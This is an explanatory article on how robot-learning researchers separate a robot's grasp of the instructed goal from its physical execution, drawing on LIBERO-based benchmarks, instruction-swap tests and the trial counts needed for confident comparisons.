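# Testing Whether Robots Understand Their Tasks as Well as Execute Them Precisely

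## What it means for a robot to understand a task and to execute it

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body, real or simulated. Most of the agents discussed here are robot arms that try to follow instructions in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on the stove". They fail in two different ways. Sometimes the arm moves badly. For example, the gripper closes a few millimetres to the side of the handle, or the cup slips out on the way. At other times the arm moves well but has the wrong goal, such as delivering ketchup to someone who asked for milk. More practice at grasping would help only with the first kind of failure.

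Roboticists usually score their systems with a single number, the success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot meets the benchmark's finishing condition. A trial, also called a "rollout" or "episode", is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The success rate combines failures to understand the task with failures to execute it. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups published tests that distinguish between the two.

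### From an instruction to a movement

A policy is the function that turns camera images and the user's request into a robot's motor commands. Today it is usually a neural network. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write it essentially as π(A | o), where o is the observation and A is a "chunk" of the next few actions. The observation combines the camera images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints. The formula does not require the output to depend on the instruction.

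A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts out as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text on the web to answer questions about pictures. Developers then train it on robot data to output movements. Google's RT-2, which appeared in July 2023, was the first VLA. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Google sent RT-2 a camera image with a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. RT-2 returned a string of eight numbers, which the robot read as a target position, a rotation and an opening for the gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated dozens of times for one task. For the robot data, human operators had steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. RT-2 had learned about Taylor Swift from the web, since she appeared in none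 of the demonstrations.

RT-2 was slow and jerky. Its smallest version produced about five actions a second, whereas newer models such as π0.5, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, generate up to 50 actions at once. The basic training method, imitation, has changed less. An algorithm adjusts the network until its output matches what the operator did in the same situation. Because this procedure compares only movements, it doesn't penalize a network for ignoring the instruction if the network can get the movement right from the picture alone. Some developers now add reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts, as Kadam and Parsa report, but demonstrations remain the usual starting point.

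Most world-action models start from a network that generates video clips, which developers train to predict both how the scene will change and which action to take. In the notation above, the model learns p(O′, A | o), where O′ stands for the coming camera frames or a compressed version of them. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, groups the ways of using this prediction into four categories. A model may generate the future as video and then infer the actions that would bring it about, pass only the video network's internal features to an action module, generate frames and actions jointly, or use prediction only as an extra training task. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested LingBot-VA, which learns frames and actions together, and FastWAM, which drops the explicit prediction after training.

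The two families should have opposite weaknesses. Kadam and Parsa relay an argument from the developers of UniWAM, a world-action model, that a VLA has learned what words and objects mean but can learn physics only from robot actions, while a video network has learned how scenes change but not how to follow language. This argument is an inference from the training data and doesn't establish how either family behaves when an instruction changes.

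A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was not trained as a policy for the robot it controls. It controls the robot through a harness, the software that supplies its tools, camera views, commands and checks. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately minimal harness on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, the model receives three camera images, the state of both arms and the remaining step budget. It must then call one of two tools, either to request a new position for one or both hands or to give up. Ordinary geometric software with no learned components rejects impossible positions and converts the rest into joint movements. The next observation includes the distance between the requested position and the one the arm reached. Zhang and colleagues left out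 ready-made "pick" and "place" commands because these would have solved part of the task outside the model.

Other harnesses do more. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) describes a range from SayCan, in which a language model picks one learned skill at a time from a fixed menu, to Code as Policies, in which the model writes a Python program that calls perception and control functions. The harness in the *Auriga Technical Report* (StellarEdge AI Technical Team, 2026) accepts both single commands and programs. The model still chooses what to do, but the harness shows it a preview of each movement and stops the arm when the measured result strays from the plan.

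Developers can also combine these systems. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a hybrid in which π0.5 proposes each trajectory and GPT-6 Astra keeps or corrects it. Over 50 trials on RoboDojo, 85.6% of the control steps followed π0.5 and the rest came from GPT-6 Astra. When such a system fetches the wrong object, finding out which part chose it takes some work.

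### Two kinds of reliability

Semantic reliability is how consistently an agent acts on the goal and task structure that the instruction specifies. Motor reliability is how consistently it physically achieves the goal it is pursuing, whether or not that goal is the right one. A robot that always reaches for the milk when someone asks for it, but always drops the carton, is semantically reliable on that instruction and has no motor reliability.

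Both definitions concern behaviour. A robot can "understand" a task in this sense whether or not it has inner experience. Having the relevant information inside its network is not enough. Jiang and colleagues could decode the name of the requested object from the internal activity of policies that then reached for a different object.

It is not always clear whether a robot has failed to understand a task or failed to execute it. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a scene and still asked for it. The arm made a grasping motion where the bottle usually stood. This could be a perception error, a motor habit or a failure to register what the task requires, and one observation is not enough to tell which. Zhang and colleagues could not identify the cause of their own failed trials either. Even where GPT-6 Astra seemed to have interpreted the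 task correctly, they could not separate missing physical knowledge from poor perception or the limits of the harness.

Papers draw much the same contrast under other names. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) compares how often a policy shows the correct intention with how often it succeeds, and calls the difference the "Intention-Action Gap". The *Auriga Technical Report* calls it the "planning–execution gap" and measures it with a privileged action, a command available only in a test, which here moves an object directly without the arm. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, split a policy into "semantic mapping" and "physical action decision". Jiang and colleagues use "grounding gap" for a different problem, in which policies encode the requested object and handle objects well but fail to connect the two. *STAGE* (2026) likewise separates failures to recover the meaning of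 an instruction from failures to turn a recovered meaning into action. By the behavioural definition, both kinds of failure are semantic, because the robot does not act on what the user asked.

### What a task consists of

Task structure consists of a task's objects, relations, steps, order, preconditions, constraints and finishing condition. Even an ordinary household request, such as "put the milk in the fridge and close the door", has all of these.

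The objects are the milk, the fridge and a door, which the robot must recognise as the fridge's and not the kitchen's. Two relations must hold at the end: the milk is inside the fridge, and the door is shut. The order matters, although the word "and" does not specify it, because the robot cannot put the milk in once the door is closed. A precondition is something that must be true before a step can begin. The door must be open before the milk goes in, so a robot that finds it closed must open it, even though nobody mentioned that step. A one-armed robot already holding the carton may have to set it down to pull the handle. Constraints, which people seldom state, limit how the robot may do the task. For example, it should keep the carton upright and leave the eggs unbroken. The finishing condition defines when the task is done, and a programmer might write it as In(milk, fridge) and Closed(door).

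*Physical AI* (2026) similarly divides a task specification into acceptable outcomes, constraints on execution, preferences among acceptable solutions, and a way of checking the result. It also distinguishes the goal from the plan. The goal of having the milk in a closed fridge is the same for any robot, while the plan depends on the robot's body and whether the door is open.

A robot can get a task wrong in many ways without fumbling anything. It can take the juice instead of the milk, put the milk in the freezer, or leave the door ajar. It can also satisfy the finishing condition, that the milk is in the fridge and the door is closed, and still break a constraint by leaving the carton on its side, dripping onto the vegetables.

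### Right and wrong goals, good and bad execution

Combining the two kinds of reliability gives four possible outcomes for a single trial. The examples in the lower row come from target replacement, a test that changes the object named in the instruction but leaves the scene unchanged.

| | Good execution | Bad execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Right goal** | GPT-6 Astra, working through the harness of the *Auriga Technical Report*, misses a grasp while building a tower, grasps again and completes it. | GPT-6 Astra, working through the thinner harness of Zhang and colleagues, knocks over the tower while reaching for the next block. |
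| **Wrong goal** | GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, receives a request for a new object and completes the old task with the old object (Jiang and colleagues). | π0.5 receives the same kind of request, goes for the old object and fails to complete the old task as well (Jiang and colleagues). |

The lower row also shows that robots can rank in opposite orders on the two reliabilities. In the simulated scenes of Jiang and colleagues, GR00T N1.7 went for the old object in 96.5% of trials and completed the old task in 90.9%, so about 94% of its misdirected attempts succeeded. For π0.5 the figures were 86.5% and 69.5%, or about 80%. GR00T N1.7 executed its movements more reliably, but it went for the object named in the instruction in only 1.3% of trials, against 13.0% for π0.5.

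A robot that executes a wrong goal well looks competent to an onlooker, since its approach is steady, its grip holds and the object lands in the basket. An onlooker who has not heard the instruction cannot distinguish such a trial from a correct one. Even knowing the instruction does not help when it asks for what the robot would have done anyway. AI safety researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. A wrong goal is also easy to miss when the robot executes it badly, because a dropped object looks like clumsiness whatever the robot was trying to fetch.

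### LIBERO, the benchmark behind many of the tests

The simulated scenes in that experiment come from LIBERO, a tabletop benchmark that Kadam and Parsa describe as the most widely reported for VLAs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built it to study how well a robot that learns one task after another keeps and reuses what it has learned. It has 130 tasks for a simulated arm, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by human operators.

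The tasks fall into four suites. In all ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, but the table holds two identical bowls, distinguishable only by location. In LIBERO-Object, the robot must handle a different object in each of the ten tasks. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their arrangement fixed and varies what the robot should do with them. LIBERO-100 mixes all these demands in 90 short tasks and ten long ones. Later papers, including that of Jiang and colleagues, report results for the ten long tasks, called LIBERO-Long, beside the three small suites instead of results for the full hundred.

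Each trial is scored as a success or a failure, with no partial credit. Each task has a list of conditions, such as In(A, B) or Open(X), which the simulator checks against its own record of the scene. The trial ends in success as soon as all of them are true, and in failure if time runs out first. Policies usually get 50 trials per task. The best scores are now close to 100%. Kadam and Parsa list 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, 97.9% for Qwen-VLA and 98.6% for SimVLA, which had no earlier training on robot data.

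These scores are partly due to how closely the tests resemble the training. Zhou and colleagues point out that a LIBERO test task has the same instruction, background, objects and success condition as the task in the demonstrations. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. In LIBERO-Object, each scene has its own usual target, so a policy can learn to target the salad dressing whenever a particular table appears. This is a scene shortcut, in which the policy infers the task from how the scene looks, without using the instruction. The shortcut is less available in LIBERO-Goal, because its ten tasks share one arrangement of objects.

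The original experiments hinted at the problem. Liu and colleagues found that policies given a full description of each task, encoded by a language model, did no better than policies given only an encoded task label. Those policies were small networks that learned the tasks in sequence, so the result does not carry over directly to present-day VLAs.

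## Why a success rate cannot tell understanding from execution

To complete a requested task, a robot has to pursue the right goal and then carry it out. The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(right goal) × P(execution succeeds | right goal)

The vertical bar means "given". P(right goal) is the robot's semantic reliability, and the other factor is its motor reliability when it has the right goal. A success rate estimates only the product of the two, and many pairs of numbers have the same product.

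### Two robots with the same score

Suppose two robots attempt 100 trials each. Robot A reads the goal correctly in 90 trials and achieves its chosen goal 80% of the time, whether or not that goal is the right one. Robot B reads the goal correctly in 80 trials and achieves its chosen goal 90% of the time, again regardless of whether it is right. The trials then divide as follows.

| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
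|---|---|---|
| Completes the right task | 72 | 72 |
| Attempts the right task and fails | 18 | 8 |
| Completes the wrong task | 8 | 18 |
| Attempts the wrong task and fails | 2 | 2 |

Both robots score 72%, but B completes the wrong task more than twice as often, so it would probably be more dangerous in a hospital pharmacy. The robots also need different improvements. Perfect execution would raise A's score to 90% but B's only to 80%, while perfect understanding of the goal would raise A's to 80% and B's to 90%.

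The product formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, provided that a robot can meet the finishing condition only by pursuing the right goal, but sometimes a robot can meet it while pursuing the wrong one. NVIDIA, which developed the RoboLab simulation platform, describes a trial in which a policy had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. The policy also put an orange in the bin, but the trial still met the condition, which covered only the bottles. A robot whose goal was to clear the whole table could also pass this test.

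The assumption of equal skill affects only the bottom two rows of the table. It fails if a robot's mistaken goals are unusually easy or hard for it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that VLAs tend to fall back on well-practised training tasks when instructed to do something else. If Robot B did the same, its wrong goals would be the tasks it performs best, and it would complete more than 18 of them.

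Independence matters when researchers measure the two reliabilities in separate experiments and multiply the averages. A robot might always interpret and execute half of its tasks correctly, but on the other half interpret correctly only 60% of the time and execute correctly only 60% of the time. Both averages are 80%, so multiplying them gives a predicted success rate of 64%. The true rate is 68%, the average of 100% and 36%. This pattern is plausible because a small, half-hidden object is hard both to identify and to grasp. The averages also depend on which tasks the benchmark includes, so a different mix can change which of two systems scores higher.

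### A high score without the instruction

Even a separate measurement of P(right goal) can mislead if the scene alone reveals the goal. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA with the instructions masked, so it had only images. It compared this model with the same kind of model trained with instructions, using LIBERO and 24 household tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark.

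| Benchmark | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |

The model without instructions averages 71.4% over the four LIBERO suites. It fails only on LIBERO-Goal, where it does about as well as a random guess among the ten tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the arrangement reveals which of the two bowls is the target. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examined the LIBERO-Long task files and found that eight of the suite's nine scenes have only one task each.

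Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, found the same pattern with a very different policy, which has 48.9 million parameters and no pretrained vision-language model, and averages 97.0% success on LIBERO. Removing its language input cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 95.8% to 9.2% but lowered it by at most 11.2 points on any other suite. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, removing language raised success from 75.8% to 78.5% in the standard scenes.

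Lian and colleagues explain the shortcut with information theory. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The information that the action carries about the instruction, beyond what the image already reveals, has an upper limit:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, as in LIBERO-Goal, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If every scene has only one task, it is zero, and a network cannot learn from the demonstrations that the instruction matters. The bound applies only to the training data, so a network that starts from a pretrained language model may still respond to words, because robot training does not necessarily erase everything it learned before.

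Policies trained with instructions differ in how much they rely on them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) gave three such policies an empty instruction on LIBERO-Object. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of trials, while π0.5 fell from 91.0% to 31.6% and SmolVLA from 89.2% to zero. SmolVLA's drop is weak evidence that it understands instructions, since an empty instruction is unlike anything in its training and may disrupt the network. Target replacement is a better test because the policy still receives a meaningful instruction.

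### The position paper on physical reasoning

Chen, Manchester and Chen turned this kind of ambiguity into a general criticism of VLA research in their position paper of June 2026. They write a policy as

a ~ π(a | z_sem, z_phys)

Here z_sem is what the vision-language model extracts from the image and the instruction, such as the identity of the objects, their spatial relations and the goal. This is the product of "semantic mapping". The other variable, z_phys, stands for physical facts such as mass, friction and the geometry of contact. The "physical action decision" is the choice of a movement in light of both. Developers who credit a robot's skill to its vision-language model rely, according to the paper, on a semantic sufficiency assumption:

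π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem)

In words, once the robot has interpreted the scene and the request, further physical information makes little difference to what it should do. But if a full cup and an empty one look alike, the robot's interpretation, z_sem, is the same for both, even though the full one takes more force to lift.

Chen, Manchester and Chen argue that current evaluations cannot test this assumption, and they distinguish three levels of "non-identifiability":

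- *Attribution.* A success may come from correct interpretation, from robust physical skill, or from a test that resembles the training data. Splitting a task into stages shows where a robot failed but not why.
- *Source.* Even a skill that researchers have correctly classified could come from web pretraining, from robot data, or from both together. Papers usually call an object "new" if it is missing from the robot demonstrations, although the model may have seen thousands of pictures of it online. RT-2's success with Taylor Swift's photograph is a case of this kind.
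- *Representation.* Benchmarks contain only feasible instructions. If robot training destroyed a model's ability to recognise an impossible request, no score would change.

They add that developers' claims have grown while the tests have stayed much the same, a process they call "narrative drift". For example, when RT-2 approached the right object but misjudged how a pen would roll, its developers blamed a lack of robot data. That may be correct, but the evaluation could not rule out a deeper problem with the design.

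The claim about attribution is the best supported of the three. The example of robots A and B proves that a success rate alone cannot show how much is due to understanding and how much to execution. But as a description of the whole field, the claim was already too broad in June 2026, because Zhou and colleagues had changed LIBERO's instructions in 2025, and *From Intention to Execution* had scored intention separately from success.

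Researchers can also investigate the source of a skill by controlling the training. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built policies from nine vision-language models, using the same small action module and robot data each time. Policies that started from a pretrained model consistently beat policies trained from scratch, but a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it would control a robot. This result supports the paper's doubts about semantic sufficiency. However, one of the three test environments was LIBERO-Long, where a policy hardly needs the instruction, so better language skills could help little there.

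### Whether images and text can supply physical knowledge

The position paper's boldest claim is that z_sem cannot "in principle" encode physical properties, however large the model or its dataset, because image-text training never shows the consequences of an action. This claim conflates hidden facts about a particular object with general knowledge about kinds of objects.

Some facts are hidden from a camera, such as whether an opaque can is full. In *PhysCaP*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a real robot four soda cans, two sealed and two open with straws, and asked for the only empty one. A system that relied on vision alone did poorly. When the robot could lift a can and calculate its mass from the strain on its joints, it succeeded in all ten trials, whether the controlling model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

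A model can, however, learn general physical knowledge from text rather than from the robot's own experience, because people write down what things weigh and which materials are slippery. In the same experiment, the model could work out before touching anything that a sealed can was unlikely to be empty, so it lifted only the two open ones.

Such knowledge is imprecise. For five objects weighing between 13 and 963 grams, the vision-language model's estimates from a photograph were off by 151.5 grams on average, against 38.1 grams for the lifting method. An empty can and the lightest full one may differ by only 193 grams. Giving the model the raw joint readings did not significantly improve its estimates, which suggests that it also had trouble using the physical evidence it was given. Purpose-built systems extract more information from an image. *PhysVGGT* (2026) predicts friction and mass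 from a single picture, with mass estimates close to those of the median person. This contradicts the claim that such properties are "not recoverable" from static images, but it doesn't show that ordinary image-text training teaches a model to recover them.

The claim also applies to the vision-language model before robot training. A finished VLA has learned from demonstrations in which people gripped and lifted real objects, and many VLAs receive joint readings while they act. It is still unclear whether they use this information well. Lin and colleagues tested three VLAs on a simulated version of the empty-can task with four cups, and they succeeded in 0%, 4% and 23% of trials. A policy that picked a cup at random and delivered it reliably would score 25%. The two lowest scores therefore suggest that the policies struggled with the unfamiliar task as a whole, and provide little evidence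 about whether they could judge weight.

### Goals in a network that does not store them separately

One could object that the product formula doesn't describe anything real in an end-to-end network, which turns pixels and words into movements through a single computation. No part of the network has to store "the goal", so z_sem and z_phys would be labels that a theorist has imposed on one function, and P(right goal) would have no definite meaning.

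Looking inside the network does not answer the objection. Chen, Yang and colleagues used a classifier to check whether their policies' internal features identified the task. For one variant, the classifier was right every time, yet the policy completed only 37.0% of LIBERO-Goal trials. They conclude that the policy understood which task to do but lacked the visual detail to do it. But the instruction was already mixed into those features, so the classifier could identify the task even if the arm was heading for the wrong object.

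It is better to define both kinds of reliability by how the robot's behaviour responds to interventions. To measure semantic reliability, an experimenter changes the instruction, leaves the scene alone and records whether the robot's apparent goal changes to match. To measure motor reliability, the experimenter keeps the instruction, varies the weight, friction or position of the objects, and records how often the robot achieves its apparent goal. Chen, Manchester and Chen themselves propose tests of this kind and point out that they require no access to the model's internals. In one of their examples, the robot must fetch "the heavier cup" from two that look the same. The experimenter can score which cup the robot chooses separately from how well it handles the cup.

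*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applies such a definition to LIBERO. It swaps the instructions, then checks the finishing conditions of every task, not just the requested one. In one set of trials, the policy completed the requested task 28% of the time, the scene's usual task 30% of the time, and neither 42% of the time. Semantic reliability could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if none of the unfinished trials were failed attempts at the requested task, to 70%, if all of them were. To narrow that range, researchers can record which object the hand approached, or use privileged actions so that the result doesn't depend on how well the policy controls the arm.

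Interventions can also change more than the experimenter intends. A different object may be harder to grasp, so a drop in success after a new instruction does not necessarily mean the robot failed to understand it. The experimenter needs to know how well the robot handles that object when it is clearly reaching for it.

### Why the SO-101 benchmark dropped semantic difficulty

Benchmark designers often order tasks by semantic difficulty, from simple commands to ones that involve attributes and spatial relations. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, abandoned this ordering while designing tests for a cheap tabletop arm. Their preliminary experiments showed that a robot could sometimes complete the supposedly harder tasks through learned links between images and movements, so it could pass a "spatial relations" task without understanding the spatial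 relation.

The four tasks were moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box, and inserting a pen into a holder, all chosen for the demands they make on execution. Each of four policies attempted each task 20 times, for 320 trials in total. π0.5 had the highest average success rate at 56.25%, followed by Wall-X at 51.25%, ACT at 33.75% and SmolVLA at 32.5%.

Colour sorting was meant to test whether a policy connects the instruction to the right object, and no policy succeeded more than twice in 20 trials. But unstable grasping occurred in nearly all the failures, so the low scores are weak evidence of whether the policies could identify the pink block.

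Yu and Qiu also divided failures into "semantic" and "execution" categories, but the results are hard to interpret. The semantic category consists of "state mismatch", such as when a robot carries on as if it were holding an object after a failed grasp. That robot may have understood the request. They state that each failed trial received one primary cause, yet the percentages for ACT add up to 300%, so the raters must often have marked several. Their finding that execution failures dominate is believable for a cheap, imprecise arm, but these categories do not measure it cleanly.

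### RoboLab's diagnostic scores

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the semantic tasks but records more about each trial. It tests policies trained on real-world robot data in 120 simulated tasks. The platform gives partial credit for steps such as grasping an object, moving it over the target and releasing it. It also logs dropped objects, collisions and grasps of the wrong object, and measures how smooth and direct the movement was.

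On the most complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded in only 13.5% of trials but averaged 0.44 out of 1 in score. Yang and colleagues infer that current policies often "partially understand the task but fail in the final stages of execution". Partial credit alone cannot establish this, because a robot that puts away two of four cups gets about half the credit whether it dropped the other two or never registered that it should move them. The event log is more informative because it records drops and wrong-object grasps differently.

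Smooth movement can be a misleading sign of understanding. GR00T N1.6 moved more smoothly on average than π0.5, but it succeeded in 7.2% of all trials, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. Varying the wording separates understanding from execution more directly. With vaguer instructions for the same goals in the same scenes, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. The required movements had not changed, so the drop came from how the policy responded to language.

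### How many trials a comparison needs

These percentages are estimates from a limited number of trials. A common way to express their uncertainty is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution of the number of successes in repeated independent trials. For k successes in n trials, the lower end of the 95% interval is the true success rate at which k or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would occur that rarely. Across repeated experiments, at least 95% of intervals built this way contain the true rate.

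In NVIDIA's example of a policy that succeeds in 90% of its trials, the confidence interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9% after 70 trials and from 88.0% to 91.8% after 1,030. Almost fifteen times as many trials make the interval about a quarter as wide. *Physical AI* shows that even after 20 successes in 20 trials, the true rate could be as low as 83.2%. To tell a 60% policy from a 70% policy with conventional levels of confidence, researchers need about 356 trials of each.

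Many published comparisons fall far short of this. In the SO-101 study, ACT beat SmolVLA by 27 successes to 26 in 80 trials, and Yu and Qiu warn against reading much into the difference. RoboLab runs ten trials per task, so the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way for a policy that succeeds half the time. Yang and colleagues therefore compare policies by their totals over many tasks.

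Separating semantic from motor failures requires even more trials, because each kind of failure is less common than failure overall. Robot A did the wrong task in 8 of 100 trials, which gives an interval of about 4% to 15%. Robot B did so in 18 of 100, which gives about 11% to 27%. The intervals overlap, so even a hundred trials each would barely establish that B is more prone to wrong goals. Graded scores can help, since each trial then provides more information than a pass or a fail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports a case in which establishing a difference took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 trials with a continuous score.

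The Clopper-Pearson guarantee also requires independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), an industrial benchmark in which a robot does one job after another without a reset, warns that each job depends on how earlier ones left the workspace. Treating the jobs as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the relevant number for claims about new objects is how many objects the robot tried, so a hundred grasps of one unfamiliar mug are evidence about only one mug. Similarly, the usual 500 trials on LIBERO-Goal repeat ten instructions 50 times each, so they sample movements far more than language.

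## Changing the instruction while the scene stays the same

To find out whether a robot acts on its instruction or only on what it sees, researchers put the same objects in the same places, start the arm in the same pose, and run the policy first with the original instruction and then with a different one. If the robot's behaviour changes when the requested task changes, but not when the instruction is only reworded, the instruction is guiding it.

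One scene in LIBERO-Object contains a basket and six groceries, including ketchup and milk. In the demonstrations, the ketchup always goes into the basket. For a target replacement, the experimenter restores the scene exactly, asks for the milk instead, and records which object the hand approaches and which one ends up in the basket. Both requests require a similar grasp and the same destination, so if the robot still puts the ketchup in the basket, the cause is probably not a lack of skill.

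Target replacement is one of four common changes, and they call for different behaviour.

| Change | Example | What the robot should do | What a robot does if it ignores the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Put the ketchup into the basket" | Deliver the ketchup | Delivers the ketchup |
| Different valid target | A request for the milk | Deliver the milk | Delivers the ketchup |
| Nonsense or unrelated sentence | "xxx" | Start no task | Delivers the ketchup |
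| Missing object | A request for something that is not there | Stop or report the problem | Delivers the ketchup, or grasps at the empty spot |

A robot that ignores language passes the paraphrase test perfectly, so that test is weak evidence of understanding without at least one of the others. In the missing-object test, the experimenter either removes the requested object, which changes the scene, or leaves the scene unchanged and names an object that was never in it. Most policies output only movements, so the closest they can come to reporting a problem is to stay still. They have had little chance to learn even this, because demonstrations always show somebody doing a task.

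### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Two benchmarks from October 2025 applied these tests to policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO. In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues replaced a request for salad dressing with "xxx" or a string of random letters, and the arm followed almost the same path to the salad dressing. When they kept the instruction but swapped the bottle for alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. These are illustrative cases, like the grasp at the empty spot where the bottle had been, and the paper gives no rates for them. Zhou and colleagues did measure success over 50 trials per task when they changed what the robot had to do, and it fell close to zero. A policy that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction.

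In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven conditions for ten policies, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered success rates by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest drop of the seven, and OpenVLA-OFT's rate fell by only 15.6. They considered whether the policies might understand paraphrases well, pick out a few keywords, or hardly use the instruction. The keyword explanation seemed unlikely because some rewordings replaced the keywords.

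Two further experiments pointed to the third explanation. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO-Object when it was given no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm tended to carry on with the original task. A policy that understood language well would have followed the new instruction at least some of the time.

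Results differ on which tasks suffer when the instruction is missing. Fei and colleagues saw a large drop in success only on LIBERO-Long and suggested that long tasks need more guidance. *When Vision Overrides Language* repeated the experiment with OpenVLA-OFT and found 85.0% success on LIBERO-Long but 10.0% on LIBERO-Goal. The later result agrees with the experiments that trained policies without language, in which LIBERO-Goal was also the suite where success collapsed.

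### Rewording and damaging the instruction

LIBERO-Goal puts ten tasks in one scene, so a policy cannot do well there without using the instruction. This makes it good for testing paraphrases. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite LIBERO-Goal's instructions in five ways without changing the tasks. The examples below are versions of "Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet".

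| Rewording | Example | π0 success | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | "Move the wine bottle onto the cabinet top" | 91.4% | 95.0% |
| Extra clause | Begins "Once you've got a steady hold" | 55.8% | 93.2% |
| Split into steps | Move the bottle over the cabinet, then release it | 28.4% | 90.6% |
| Irrelevant detail | Mentions that the drawers may be open or closed | 42.4% | 68.6% |
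| Descriptions instead of names | The bottle becomes a sealed container for "grape-based drinks" | 7.4% | 30.4% |

The movements are the same in every row, so the differences come from how the policies respond to language. π0.5 handles much more variation in the instructions than its predecessor π0. The last rewording is a riddle that might slow a person down too, but the failures with an irrelevant detail are harder to excuse. Opening a drawer is one of the other tasks in this scene, so the word "drawers" may steer the policy towards that task instead of the requested one, although a success rate alone can't confirm this.

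Zhan and colleagues also masked more and more of the words in the instructions across all four LIBERO suites. π0.5's success rate fell from 95.2% with the full instruction to 92.7% at the lightest level of masking and 55.5% at the heaviest. With a blank instruction it was 50.1%, close to the 51.7% that *When Vision Overrides Language* measured for the same model.

They count a higher score on these damaged instructions as better, and one version of their method raised π0.5's success with a blank instruction to 70.5%. But a blank instruction specifies no task, so a robot that starts one is guessing what the user wants from the look of the table, and the improved version guesses more often. Continuing with the obvious task may be sensible when the instruction is only lightly damaged, but when it is blank, the higher score means the robot is less semantically reliable.

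### Asking for another object in the scene

In February 2026, *When Vision Overrides Language* introduced LIBERO-CF (CF stands for "counterfactual"). LIBERO-CF keeps LIBERO's layouts but assigns them 50 alternative tasks, in four suites. CF-Spatial has 15 tasks that target objects that were previously part of the background. CF-Object has ten tasks with a different target object, and CF-Long has ten longer tasks with new targets. CF-OOD has 15 tasks involving objects that the policy did not encounter during training on LIBERO.

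LIBERO-CF has two scores. The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the requested object, even if the robot then fails the task, and the success rate is the share in which the robot completes the whole task. LIBERO-CF also calculates both scores for the old task from the demonstrations. These are the averages over the four suites.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched old object | Completed old task |
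|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

Averaged across suites, all three policies completed the old task several times as often as the one in the new instruction. Results varied widely between suites. π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials on CF-Spatial but only 6.0% on CF-Object.

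The grounding rate is generous because it counts accidental touches of the right object. On CF-Spatial, π0's rates for the requested object and the old one add up to 108%, so it must have touched both in some trials. A touch therefore doesn't show that the robot chose the object.

Another experiment removed the old target from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. On average, the three policies now touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials instead of 39.0%, and their success rate doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. So in many of the earlier failures, the policy could do the requested task but went for the old target instead. Some of the gain could also come from the less crowded table.

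Jiang and colleagues extended target replacement to world-action models and real robots in October 2026. In LIBERO-Object, they took ten scenes with six objects each and asked in turn for each of the five objects other than the original target. All five were visible, within reach, and appeared somewhere in the training data. They recorded whether the robot committed to an approach separately from whether it completed the task.

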